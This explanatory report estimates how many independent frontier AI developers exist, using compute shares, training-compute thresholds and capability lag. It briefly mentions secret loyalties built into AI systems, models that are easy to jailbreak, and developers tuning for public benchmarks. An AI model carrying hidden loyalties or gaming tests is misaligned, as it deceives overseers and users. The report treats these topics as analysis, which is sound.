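# Counting independent frontier AI developers

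## What is a frontier AI developer, and why count them?

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability or computation at the time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the most familiar example. Laws define the term more narrowly because they attach duties to it. *Leading AI companies*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, attributes the world's most powerful systems to "a handful" of companies and research labs. A more exact count requires deciding which developers are close enough to the frontier to include, and whether they could act, and fail, independently of one another.

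### How developers build a frontier model

The developer begins with a base training run, which trains a neural network to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, computer code and other data. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares this to a guessing game in which the player sees the start of a sentence and has to name the next word. After each miss, the training process slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. The result is a base model, which the developer trains further to make later versions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, holds that the other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that this simple process produces.

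Further training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of good answers, on human ratings, and on problems whose solutions a program can check, to make assistants, coding tools and "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's own scores for its base models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concluded that the company's gains in that period came almost entirely from further training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the scores have improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025. These findings rest on one company's figures and a small set of test data, and Mowshowitz relays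 a concern that the pattern in the scores is an artefact of measurement. If this reading is right, a group with no large base run of its own could have made a lot of progress before 2026 by further training somebody else's base model, but would find that harder now.

In the last stage, deployment, most leading developers keep the weights on servers and sell access to them. Others publish open weights, which anyone may download, run and modify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can therefore adapt these models but cannot rebuild them from scratch. Some models never reach the public. OpenAI's published scores include an unreleased internal model that does better than anything the company sells, so a count based on public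 products can miss the actual frontier.

### What the work requires

Frontier AI developers spend most of their money on computing power. OpenAI projected that in 2022 it would spend about $416 million on computing and data and $89 million on staff, according to a record in *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

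Analysts compare computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, because a plain count of chips would ignore that newer ones do more. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's in-house TPU chips, which the institute Epoch AI rates at 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a lab with 1 million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at once. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, drawing 1.9 gigawatts of power. It used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training, and the rest for inference, which means running finished models for customers.

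OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and depend on outside investors to pay the rent. In October 2026 a Morningstar analyst said in the Associated Press article *AI companies are barrelling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026) that such companies were "burning through cash" and that selling public shares was their cheapest way to raise more. Suppliers such as Scale AI and Mercor sell training material and expert labour. Staff cost less, but a developer needs people who have run training at this scale before.

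### The developers in December 2026

Five American companies were on Epoch AI's September 2026 list of leading labs by compute use and also had their heads or senior officers sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House that month (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and makes the GPT models. Former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Google DeepMind is Google's AI lab and makes Gemini. Meta Superintelligence Labs is the AI lab of Meta, the owner of Facebook. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok chatbot. Quartz describes it as a division of SpaceX, the spaceflight company that Elon Musk controls. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing capacity that each developer used at the end of 2025.

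| Developer | Corporate owner | H100-equivalents, median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | stands alone | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | stands alone | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

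China's leading labs include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. DeepSeek publishes its weights and is probably the best known abroad. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores highest among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, which is not among Epoch AI's five.

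How many of these are at the frontier depends on where one draws the line, and the frontier moves quickly. In late October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). The leader had 58 points, Google's best entry 50 and Moonshot's 46. Three weeks later, a different Gemini model was in third place with 60, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

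The lists also depend on what information their compilers could find. Epoch AI has no formal criteria for its database of AI companies. It prioritizes firms whose models are near the frontier or whose business is among the largest, and it has left out Alibaba, despite high interest, because it lacked data. A Chinese developer may therefore be missing from a count only because it discloses little.

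### Models, developers, owners and projects

Headlines about the number of players in AI often run together four things that give different totals.

Models are the most numerous. OpenAI alone has published base-model scores for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Two companies made the five models at the top of the October ranking, so a reader who took models for developers would count five developers instead of two.

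Developers are the organisations that train AI models, which much of the AI industry does not do. You et al. distinguish developers, for whom training their own models is a core business, from application companies that build on other people's models (such as Perplexity), cloud companies, chip companies and data vendors. Press reports blur these categories. The accord of September 2026 had six corporate signatories, including Nvidia, which supplies the other five with chips.

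Some developers belong to larger companies. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs each have a parent that owns far more computing power than it gives to the lab, so Google and Google DeepMind would rank quite differently by compute. Ownership can also change without changing the number of developers. SpaceX announced in February 2026 that it had bought xAI, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, which put xAI under an owner with other businesses. An owner may also hold more than one lab, as Google did until it merged DeepMind with its other AI group, Google Brain.

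An independent project is harder to identify than any of these. Such a project tries to build frontier models, could continue, change course or stop without another project's permission, and makes mistakes that don't come from another project. Two developers with different names and owners may still not be independent in this sense. For example, SpaceX rents part of its data-centre capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, which are rivals of its own AI division.

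Several kinds of tie between developers can expose them to what engineers call common-cause failure, in which a single fault or event disables several supposedly separate units at once. Common ownership means that the same investors hold stakes in competing firms. A chokepoint supplier is one whose refusal to supply would stop or seriously slow one or more developers, such as a cloud company when a lab has nowhere else to train. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, the teacher, which can pass on the teacher's errors along with its skills. A model's lineage is the chain of base models and teacher models it descends from, and models from different companies can share ancestors.

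The number of independent developers matters because people expect them to keep a check on one another. A rival has the technical skill to notice that a competitor's system is unsafe or has been misrepresented, and a commercial reason to make this public. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note from Forethought, argues that centralising Western work on human-level AI in a single project would leave fewer actors able to expose malpractice and make it easier to build secret loyalties into a system without detection. Rivalry also gives developers reasons to hurry, and Forethought is unsure whether its benefits outweigh this risk. Developers can check one another only to the extent that they are independent. A lab that relies on a rival's parent company for its chips may hesitate to accuse that rival, and a lab that trained its model on a rival's outputs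 may share the flaw it ought to catch.

### From a list of names to an effective number

A bare count treats a giant and a straggler alike. Economists who study market concentration start instead from shares, the fraction of some total that each firm holds. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the shares gives large firms more weight. Competition authorities usually write the shares as percentages, which gives the HHI a maximum of 10,000. If the shares are written as fractions, the maximum is 1, and an HHI based on chips is the chance that two chips picked at random (putting the first one back) belong to the same firm.

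The inverse, 1/HHI, is the effective number, which is the number of equal-sized, fully separate units that would give the observed concentration. Four firms with a quarter of the market each have an HHI of 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 and an effective number of 4. If one firm has 70% and three have 10% each, the HHI is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52 and the effective number is about 1.9. The second market also has four firms, but it is about as concentrated as one split equally between two.

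The formula does not show whether the firms are separate. If two of the four equal firms in the first case take orders from the same owner, the shares become 50, 25 and 25, the HHI rises to 0.375, and the effective number drops from 4 to about 2.7. Somebody has to decide which firms count as one unit before doing the arithmetic, and that decision can change the result as much as the shares do.

Applying the method to the medians in the table above gives an HHI of 0.22 and an effective number of about 4.5 for the five American labs. The uncertainty about Google DeepMind has a fairly small effect, since moving its figure to either end of its interval keeps the effective number between about 4.1 and 4.5. Omitting every lab outside the United States and treating the five as wholly independent are much larger weaknesses.

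The effective number also depends on which total is used to calculate the firms' shares. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If we assume for simplicity that revenue is split evenly within each group, the eight firms have an effective number of about 2.4 by revenue, only 0.4 more than the two American firms alone. The Chinese firms are much closer to the leaders in model quality than in revenue.

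Governments have mostly preferred to use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer with a lot of the capacity shown in the table may still use little training compute on each model, because it can spread its chips over many small runs. A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which a model or its developer is counted under a law or in an analysis. Developers can work out a run's training compute before it begins, which is convenient for regulators. A threshold also gives a simple count that doesn't involve shares.

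## How many developers have crossed the training-compute thresholds?

By the middle of 2025, 12 organisations had each trained at least one publicly known model with 10^25 FLOP or more, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Only Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) had a model estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. These counts come from grouping a list of 33 models published by Epoch AI by developer. Few of the developers disclose how much compute they used, so the counts depend on how Epoch AI finds large models and estimates their training compute.

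### How Epoch AI finds and measures large models

Epoch AI looked for candidates among recent releases from leading labs, the top scorers on AI benchmarks, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It checked every recent release from seven companies that it knew to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. No Microsoft model made the list. For lesser-known labs, it relied on test scores. Any model that scored at least as well as the lowest-scoring model known to have passed 10^25 FLOP became a candidate, with a slightly lower bar on Chinese leaderboards. This method could miss a large model with no published scores.

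Where a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch AI calculates the compute directly. The usual rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and an estimated training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which by this rule corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

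For GPT-4, Epoch AI worked from the hardware and the length of the run instead:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Epoch AI puts utilisation, the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice, at 20–60%. An H100 can do 990 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% utilisation, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s, and a run of 10^25 needs about 2,900. At the end of 2025, even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American labs by capacity, had about 20 times the capacity needed for the larger run.

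When a developer discloses too little for either calculation, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses the other model's scores to read a compute figure off each curve, and takes the median as its estimate. To check the method, Epoch AI left out models of known compute one at a time and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

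Errors of that size matter for models near the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. If Alibaba had published nothing about the model, the company would probably be the thirteenth organisation on the list. The method overestimates training compute for efficient models in particular, because a good score leads to a high estimate regardless of how efficiently the model was trained. Epoch AI did not use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models used to fit the curves, or for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute when they answer.

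Eight of the 33 models, all from OpenAI or Google, have no numerical training-compute estimate. Epoch AI included them because they perform well and their makers have the necessary hardware. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is included because it outperformed Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly under 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes fall below the line but can't confidently rule out. One is Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, which has no model among the 33. So the number of organisations could be higher than 12. It could also be lower, because some estimates just above the line may be too high.

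### From 33 models to two developers

The table groups the 33 models by maker and gives the largest estimate for each. Epoch AI's labels describe its confidence in the figure.

| Organisation | Models listed | Largest estimate (FLOP) | Model | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Grok-3 | high-precision |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Claude Opus 4 | speculative |
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 | GPT-4.5 | low-precision |
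| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 | Llama 4 Behemoth | high-precision |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | low-precision |
| Z.ai | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | GLM-4-Plus | low-precision |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Doubao-pro | high-precision |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Mistral Large 2 | low-precision |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Nemotron-4 340B | high-precision |
| Saudi Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Aramco Metabrain AI | low-precision |
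| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Pangu Ultra | high-precision |
| Inflection AI | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Inflection-2 | high-precision |

The twelve developers above 10^25 FLOP include an oil company and a chip supplier but not DeepSeek, whose V3 model used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold. Moonshot and Alibaba are also missing. Inflection AI is included, although its founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft in March 2024. This is because the list covers every model ever trained above the threshold, so it keeps developers that have since stopped competing. Raising the threshold to 2 × 10^25 FLOP would remove four of the twelve, and Mistral would only just remain.

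Fewer developers are close to the largest training run on the list, Grok-3, which is estimated at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Five organisations have a listed model within a factor of ten of that: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The evidence for Meta and Google is weaker. Meta's inclusion depends on Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch AI listed it, and Meta's next-largest model falls short. Google's depends on a model from 2023, since its newer Gemini models are among the eight with no estimate. Google is surely well above the figure in the table, but the table doesn't show by how much.

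Only xAI and Anthropic have trained models estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for Anthropic is extrapolated from its smaller models, and Epoch AI thinks the figure probably lies between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the count could be one. It could also be three or more if OpenAI or Google models without estimates used enough compute.

### How the count has changed

Epoch AI's published list stops in mid-2025. In the table below, the model counts before then are Epoch AI figures reproduced in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The last column is derived from the release dates of the models on the list.

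| By | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Organisations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2023 | 4 | 3 |
| End of 2024 | 24 | 11 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 12 |

OpenAI, Google and Inflection AI were the first three developers to cross the thresholds. Eight more followed in 2024, and Huawei was the only newcomer in the first half of 2025. The number of models grew by nine in that half-year, nearly all from companies that had already crossed, so the growth in models is a poor measure of growth in developers.

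No equally clear figure exists for 2026. Epoch AI updated its database files on 24 November 2026, but the public page gives no totals by developer or year. The number of organisations above 10^25 has very likely risen since mid-2025, given how little hardware a run of that size now takes. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

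Some published figures are wrong. A news item from the same month, Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold*, credits Epoch AI with counting 12 "notable AI models" above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI had counted about 30 models a year earlier. The mid-2025 list has 12 organisations, so somebody probably reported the number of organisations as the number of models. In May the same site published *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled*, which gives a new count of more than 30. Most of that apparent increase must come from the earlier mistake. The May item also gives the growth of training compute as 44-fold a year, almost nine times Epoch AI's figure.

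### What the forecasts expected

Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 cover the same topic, but both count models rather than developers. Kumar and Manning began with the world's total compute for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest training run used about 90% of the total. Their simulation added models to each size class until the compute for that class ran out, and they ran it a thousand times.

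Kumar and Manning's assumption about the share of a year's training compute that goes into the largest run directly affects the number of developers. If the share is 50%, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it is 5%, up to 20 can. The share has varied from 46% for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 10% in 2024. Kumar and Manning gave more weight to low shares from 2025 onwards because they expected newcomers to keep joining, and cited xAI, Inflection AI and Mistral as examples. Inflection AI has since left frontier development.

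Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead from the largest training run. It estimates that run's compute in each future year by multiplying the money invested in the hardware by its performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then estimates the sizes of other models from the historical pattern of sizes relative to the largest. In the middle scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, a single training cluster costs $200 billion by 2030, and the number of notable models with compute estimates rises by 18% a year. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion per cluster, and only one or two developers can sustain it. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion.

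The table compares the two. The figures in brackets are Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals and Epoch AI's conservative and aggressive scenarios.

| By the end of | Kumar and Manning, above 10^25 | Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 | Epoch AI, above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | about 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | about 80 |
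| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | |
| 2029 | | | 235 (61–528) |

The forecasts are close for 2026 and then diverge because Epoch AI projects faster growth. Kumar and Manning checked theirs against the years 2020 to 2023, and all the observed counts fell inside their intervals. However, they had fitted the model to data from those same years, which weakens this evidence. Their estimate of 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, against 24 observed, used the actual size of that year's largest run.

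Publicly known training runs above 10^26 FLOP have probably fallen behind both forecasts. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary of its findings still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of 4.6-fold a year would have produced a run of about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is barely more than the figure listed for GPT-4.5 and below the 10^26 threshold.

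Part of the explanation may be that developers found better uses for their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI's Josh You as saying that the companies put a lot of compute into experiments to find which training recipes work. The article adds that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model without being markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. If so, a developer could reasonably have chosen smaller runs and still be at the frontier.

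The other part is secrecy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their most compute-hungry models. Both forecasts extrapolate from models with compute estimates, so they leave out any run whose compute nobody can estimate. OpenAI's improving base-model scores in 2026 would be consistent with it having resumed larger runs without disclosing them, though it has not published the compute behind those scores.

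The total number of notable models also moved in the opposite direction from the forecasts. Epoch AI's middle scenario has it rising every year, but Stanford HAI counted 95 in 2025, fewer than in 2024. Some of the drop may disappear if Epoch AI adds models late, as it has before. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42 of the 95, or 44%.

Neither forecast can be converted into a number of developers, because the ratio of models to developers has changed over time. There were 1.3 models above 10^25 per organisation at the end of 2023 and 2.75 by mid-2025, and there is no obvious reason for the ratio to settle. Epoch AI named forecasting the number of developers as a priority for later work.

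### Why a fixed line lets in more developers every year

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If every developer's largest training run grew at that rate, a developer three years behind the leader would cross a fixed threshold three years after the leader did. On any given date, the count would include every developer whose lag is shorter than the time since the leader crossed. OpenAI released GPT-4, the first model above 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023, so by December 2026 the count at that threshold would include any developer less than three years and nine months behind. The count would rise even if nobody new started training models and nobody gained on the leader.

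If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it pulls ahead of a fixed threshold by another factor of ten about every 17 months. GPT-4's training compute was about twice the 10^25 FLOP threshold, while Grok 4's was about 50 times the threshold. Crossing it now costs a modest amount for a large company. Epoch AI estimated that an H100 cost $24,000 to $48,000 in 2023, including its share of servers and networking, so the 2,900 chips needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would have cost about $70–140 million.

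Rahman, Owen and You (2024) pointed out in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that thresholds might have to rise to stay focused on the most advanced models. The European Commission can change its threshold, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. In California, the Department of Technology must report every year from 2027 on whether the thresholds need updating (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

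### What stays below the line

Raising the threshold would worsen another problem, because models below it keep getting more capable. Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less compute, and estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Over three years that compounds to between 6-fold and 150-fold, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would match one that needed between 6 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^27 in 2023. This range is so wide that it is hard to say what level of capability a given threshold corresponds to after a few years. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which does about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

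Distillation can lower the compute much further. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, with Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the small model got 86% right and the large one 85.7%, although the large one had used nearly 60,000 times more training compute. That ratio almost certainly leaves out the compute used to train the small model before distillation. Even if the large model had used 10^25 FLOP, a sixty-thousandth of that would cover only about 3.5 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, by the rule of thumb above, and base training runs use trillions. The comparison also uses only one kind of test, and the small model would likely do worse on broader ones. Still, a developer with access to a strong teacher model can come close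 to the leaders on some skills without appearing in a compute count.

A developer can also use compute when a model answers rather than when it trains, for example by having it reason for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that training thresholds do not cover this compute, and treats them only as a useful first filter. DeepSeek is the obvious example of an important developer that stays below the thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment observes that its latest models would not meet California's threshold, even though US government testing found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

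Epoch AI can only count models that are public, usually some months after training ended, so unreleased models are also left out. For a company already counted, such as OpenAI, this delays the entry of a new model but does not change the number of developers. However, an organisation whose only large model is secret, such as a government programme, would be missing from the count. Rahman and colleagues said they did not know how many models they had missed this way, and did not say which organisations could build one. Regulators have a similar problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report, or to confirm that they have reported every run.

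### A line that moves with the largest run

Another approach is to count models whose training compute is within a set factor of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning simulated this with a factor of ten and got a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, whereas the total above any fixed threshold rose steeply. A factor of about three gave 6 to 8. The yearly figures are noisy (the actual numbers within a factor of ten were 7, 19, 16 and 11 from 2020 to 2023), but they do not rise simply because time passes. A relative threshold is therefore better for counting the developers that are keeping up with the leader. A fixed threshold is better for tracking a danger that begins at some absolute level of capability, though it would have to be lowered over time as algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach that level.

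Epoch AI's database defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top five by training compute when it came out. This definition works well for tracking trends but not for counting developers, since all five models could come from one company.

A threshold tied to the largest run also depends on knowing how large that run was. Using Grok 4 instead of Grok-3 as the benchmark raises the factor-of-ten threshold from 4.6 × 10^25 to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Google's best listed estimate. Excluding Google and Meta's unfinished model would reduce the count from five developers to three. An undisclosed run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would raise the threshold to 2 × 10^26 and leave SpaceXAI as the only developer with a published estimate above it. On the fivefold trend, some developer would have finished a run of that size by the middle of 2026.

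## How close to the leader must a developer be to count?

A count based on what models can do includes efficient developers, such as DeepSeek, that stay below the compute thresholds. But the count depends on the choice of test and on how far behind the best model a developer can be and still qualify. For 2026, it ranges from two to 47 developers.

### Eight developers or 47

The largest figure comes from the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, which counts 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks (such as reasoning and coding) in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of text models on offer rose from 22 to 453.

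The brief also counts the developers that reach what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier. This count is much smaller, and rose from 2 to 8 over about three years. The frontier is the best performance that a buyer can get at each price. A model is on it if no other model is at least as good for less money. For example, in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and cost $10.04 per task, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and cost $6.24. Both belong on a frontier drawn from those scores, because a buyer has to pay more to get the extra point. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 and scored lower than Opus 5.5, so it is not on the frontier.

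The two counts differ because they have different entry requirements. The OECD's *AIKoD* database, which this work uses, draws on the public price lists of 51 cloud providers. A developer can therefore be among the 47 with a weak model, as long as somebody sells access to it. To be among the eight, it needs a model that beats every rival at some price, and the OECD finds that a model typically stays on this frontier for only a few months.

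Neither figure measures how close a developer is to the leader, since a small, cheap model can be on the frontier and still be far less capable than the best one. The result also depends on how one measures price. The OECD uses the price per token. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis used the cost of completing a task and found only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on the frontier, although Google had the third-best model by score.

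### Measuring the gap in months

A developer's lag is the time since the leading models first reached the level of its current best model. Raschka (2026) calculated it in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a scale designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so Moonshot's lag was about three months.

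A gap between developers is easier to interpret in months than in points or percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the gap between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford's AI Index was 2.7%, and described this as near parity. A percentage depends on where the scale starts, and it doesn't show how long the follower will need to catch up.

One problem with lag is that it grows every day that a follower releases nothing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. Another problem is that models come out at intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier leaders. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that matching the follower to either one will over- or underestimate the gap, and prefers to compare smooth trend lines.

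These choices can change the measured lag by months. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the best closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted the open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months by this test, and six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright. Dividing the average gap of 8 points by the frontier's rise of 14 points a year since September 2024 gives a lag of about seven months.

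### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight developers?

According to Epoch AI, American developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The gap for open-weight models is similar because Chinese developers make most of the best ones. However, the two groups only partly overlap. Alibaba has kept the weights of its Qwen3-Max private, and Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December 2026, is American. Raschka put Ergo 177 days behind the leader, nearly twice as far as Kimi.

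Estimates for a single model can vary just as much. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' index and matched the model to GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber capabilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

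The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, using 70 short tasks that each test a specific cyber skill, and found the same four-month lag. It then tested the models on simulated attacks against whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

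AISI warned that this narrowing might not last, because two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps in cyber capability in April 2026. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was about as capable on cyber as the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the difference between their estimates doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

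A pattern of jumps and catch-up would fit the findings of *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses tests suited to each. One lab jumps ahead at the start of an era, and the others then work out what it did, partly by distillation. Open models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. Three eras are few data points for a trend, and the result depends on which models represent each era.

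Changing the tests can also change the gap. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its index, which gives 60% of the weight to tests whose questions or answers are private. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went from 3 points behind the leader to 12, and its weights were not out yet. The best models with published weights were 26 points behind, and scored lower than Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. Epoch AI has also seen open-weight models do worse on private tests, and thinks their developers plausibly optimise more aggressively for public ones. If so, public tests understate how far these developers lag behind the leader.

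### Who was ahead in November 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of everyone else, but independent testers disagreed about which of them led. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Fable 5.2 also set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). But in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields they consider most valuable for frontier AI, including chip design, biology and AI research. They found that Astra was poor at software engineering and that Fable 5.2 was expensive.

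In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that Google was the closest it had been to the frontier since February, with Gemini 4 Argon scoring 166 on Epoch AI's index. By mid-November, Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon was only two points behind Astra on Artificial Analysis' index.

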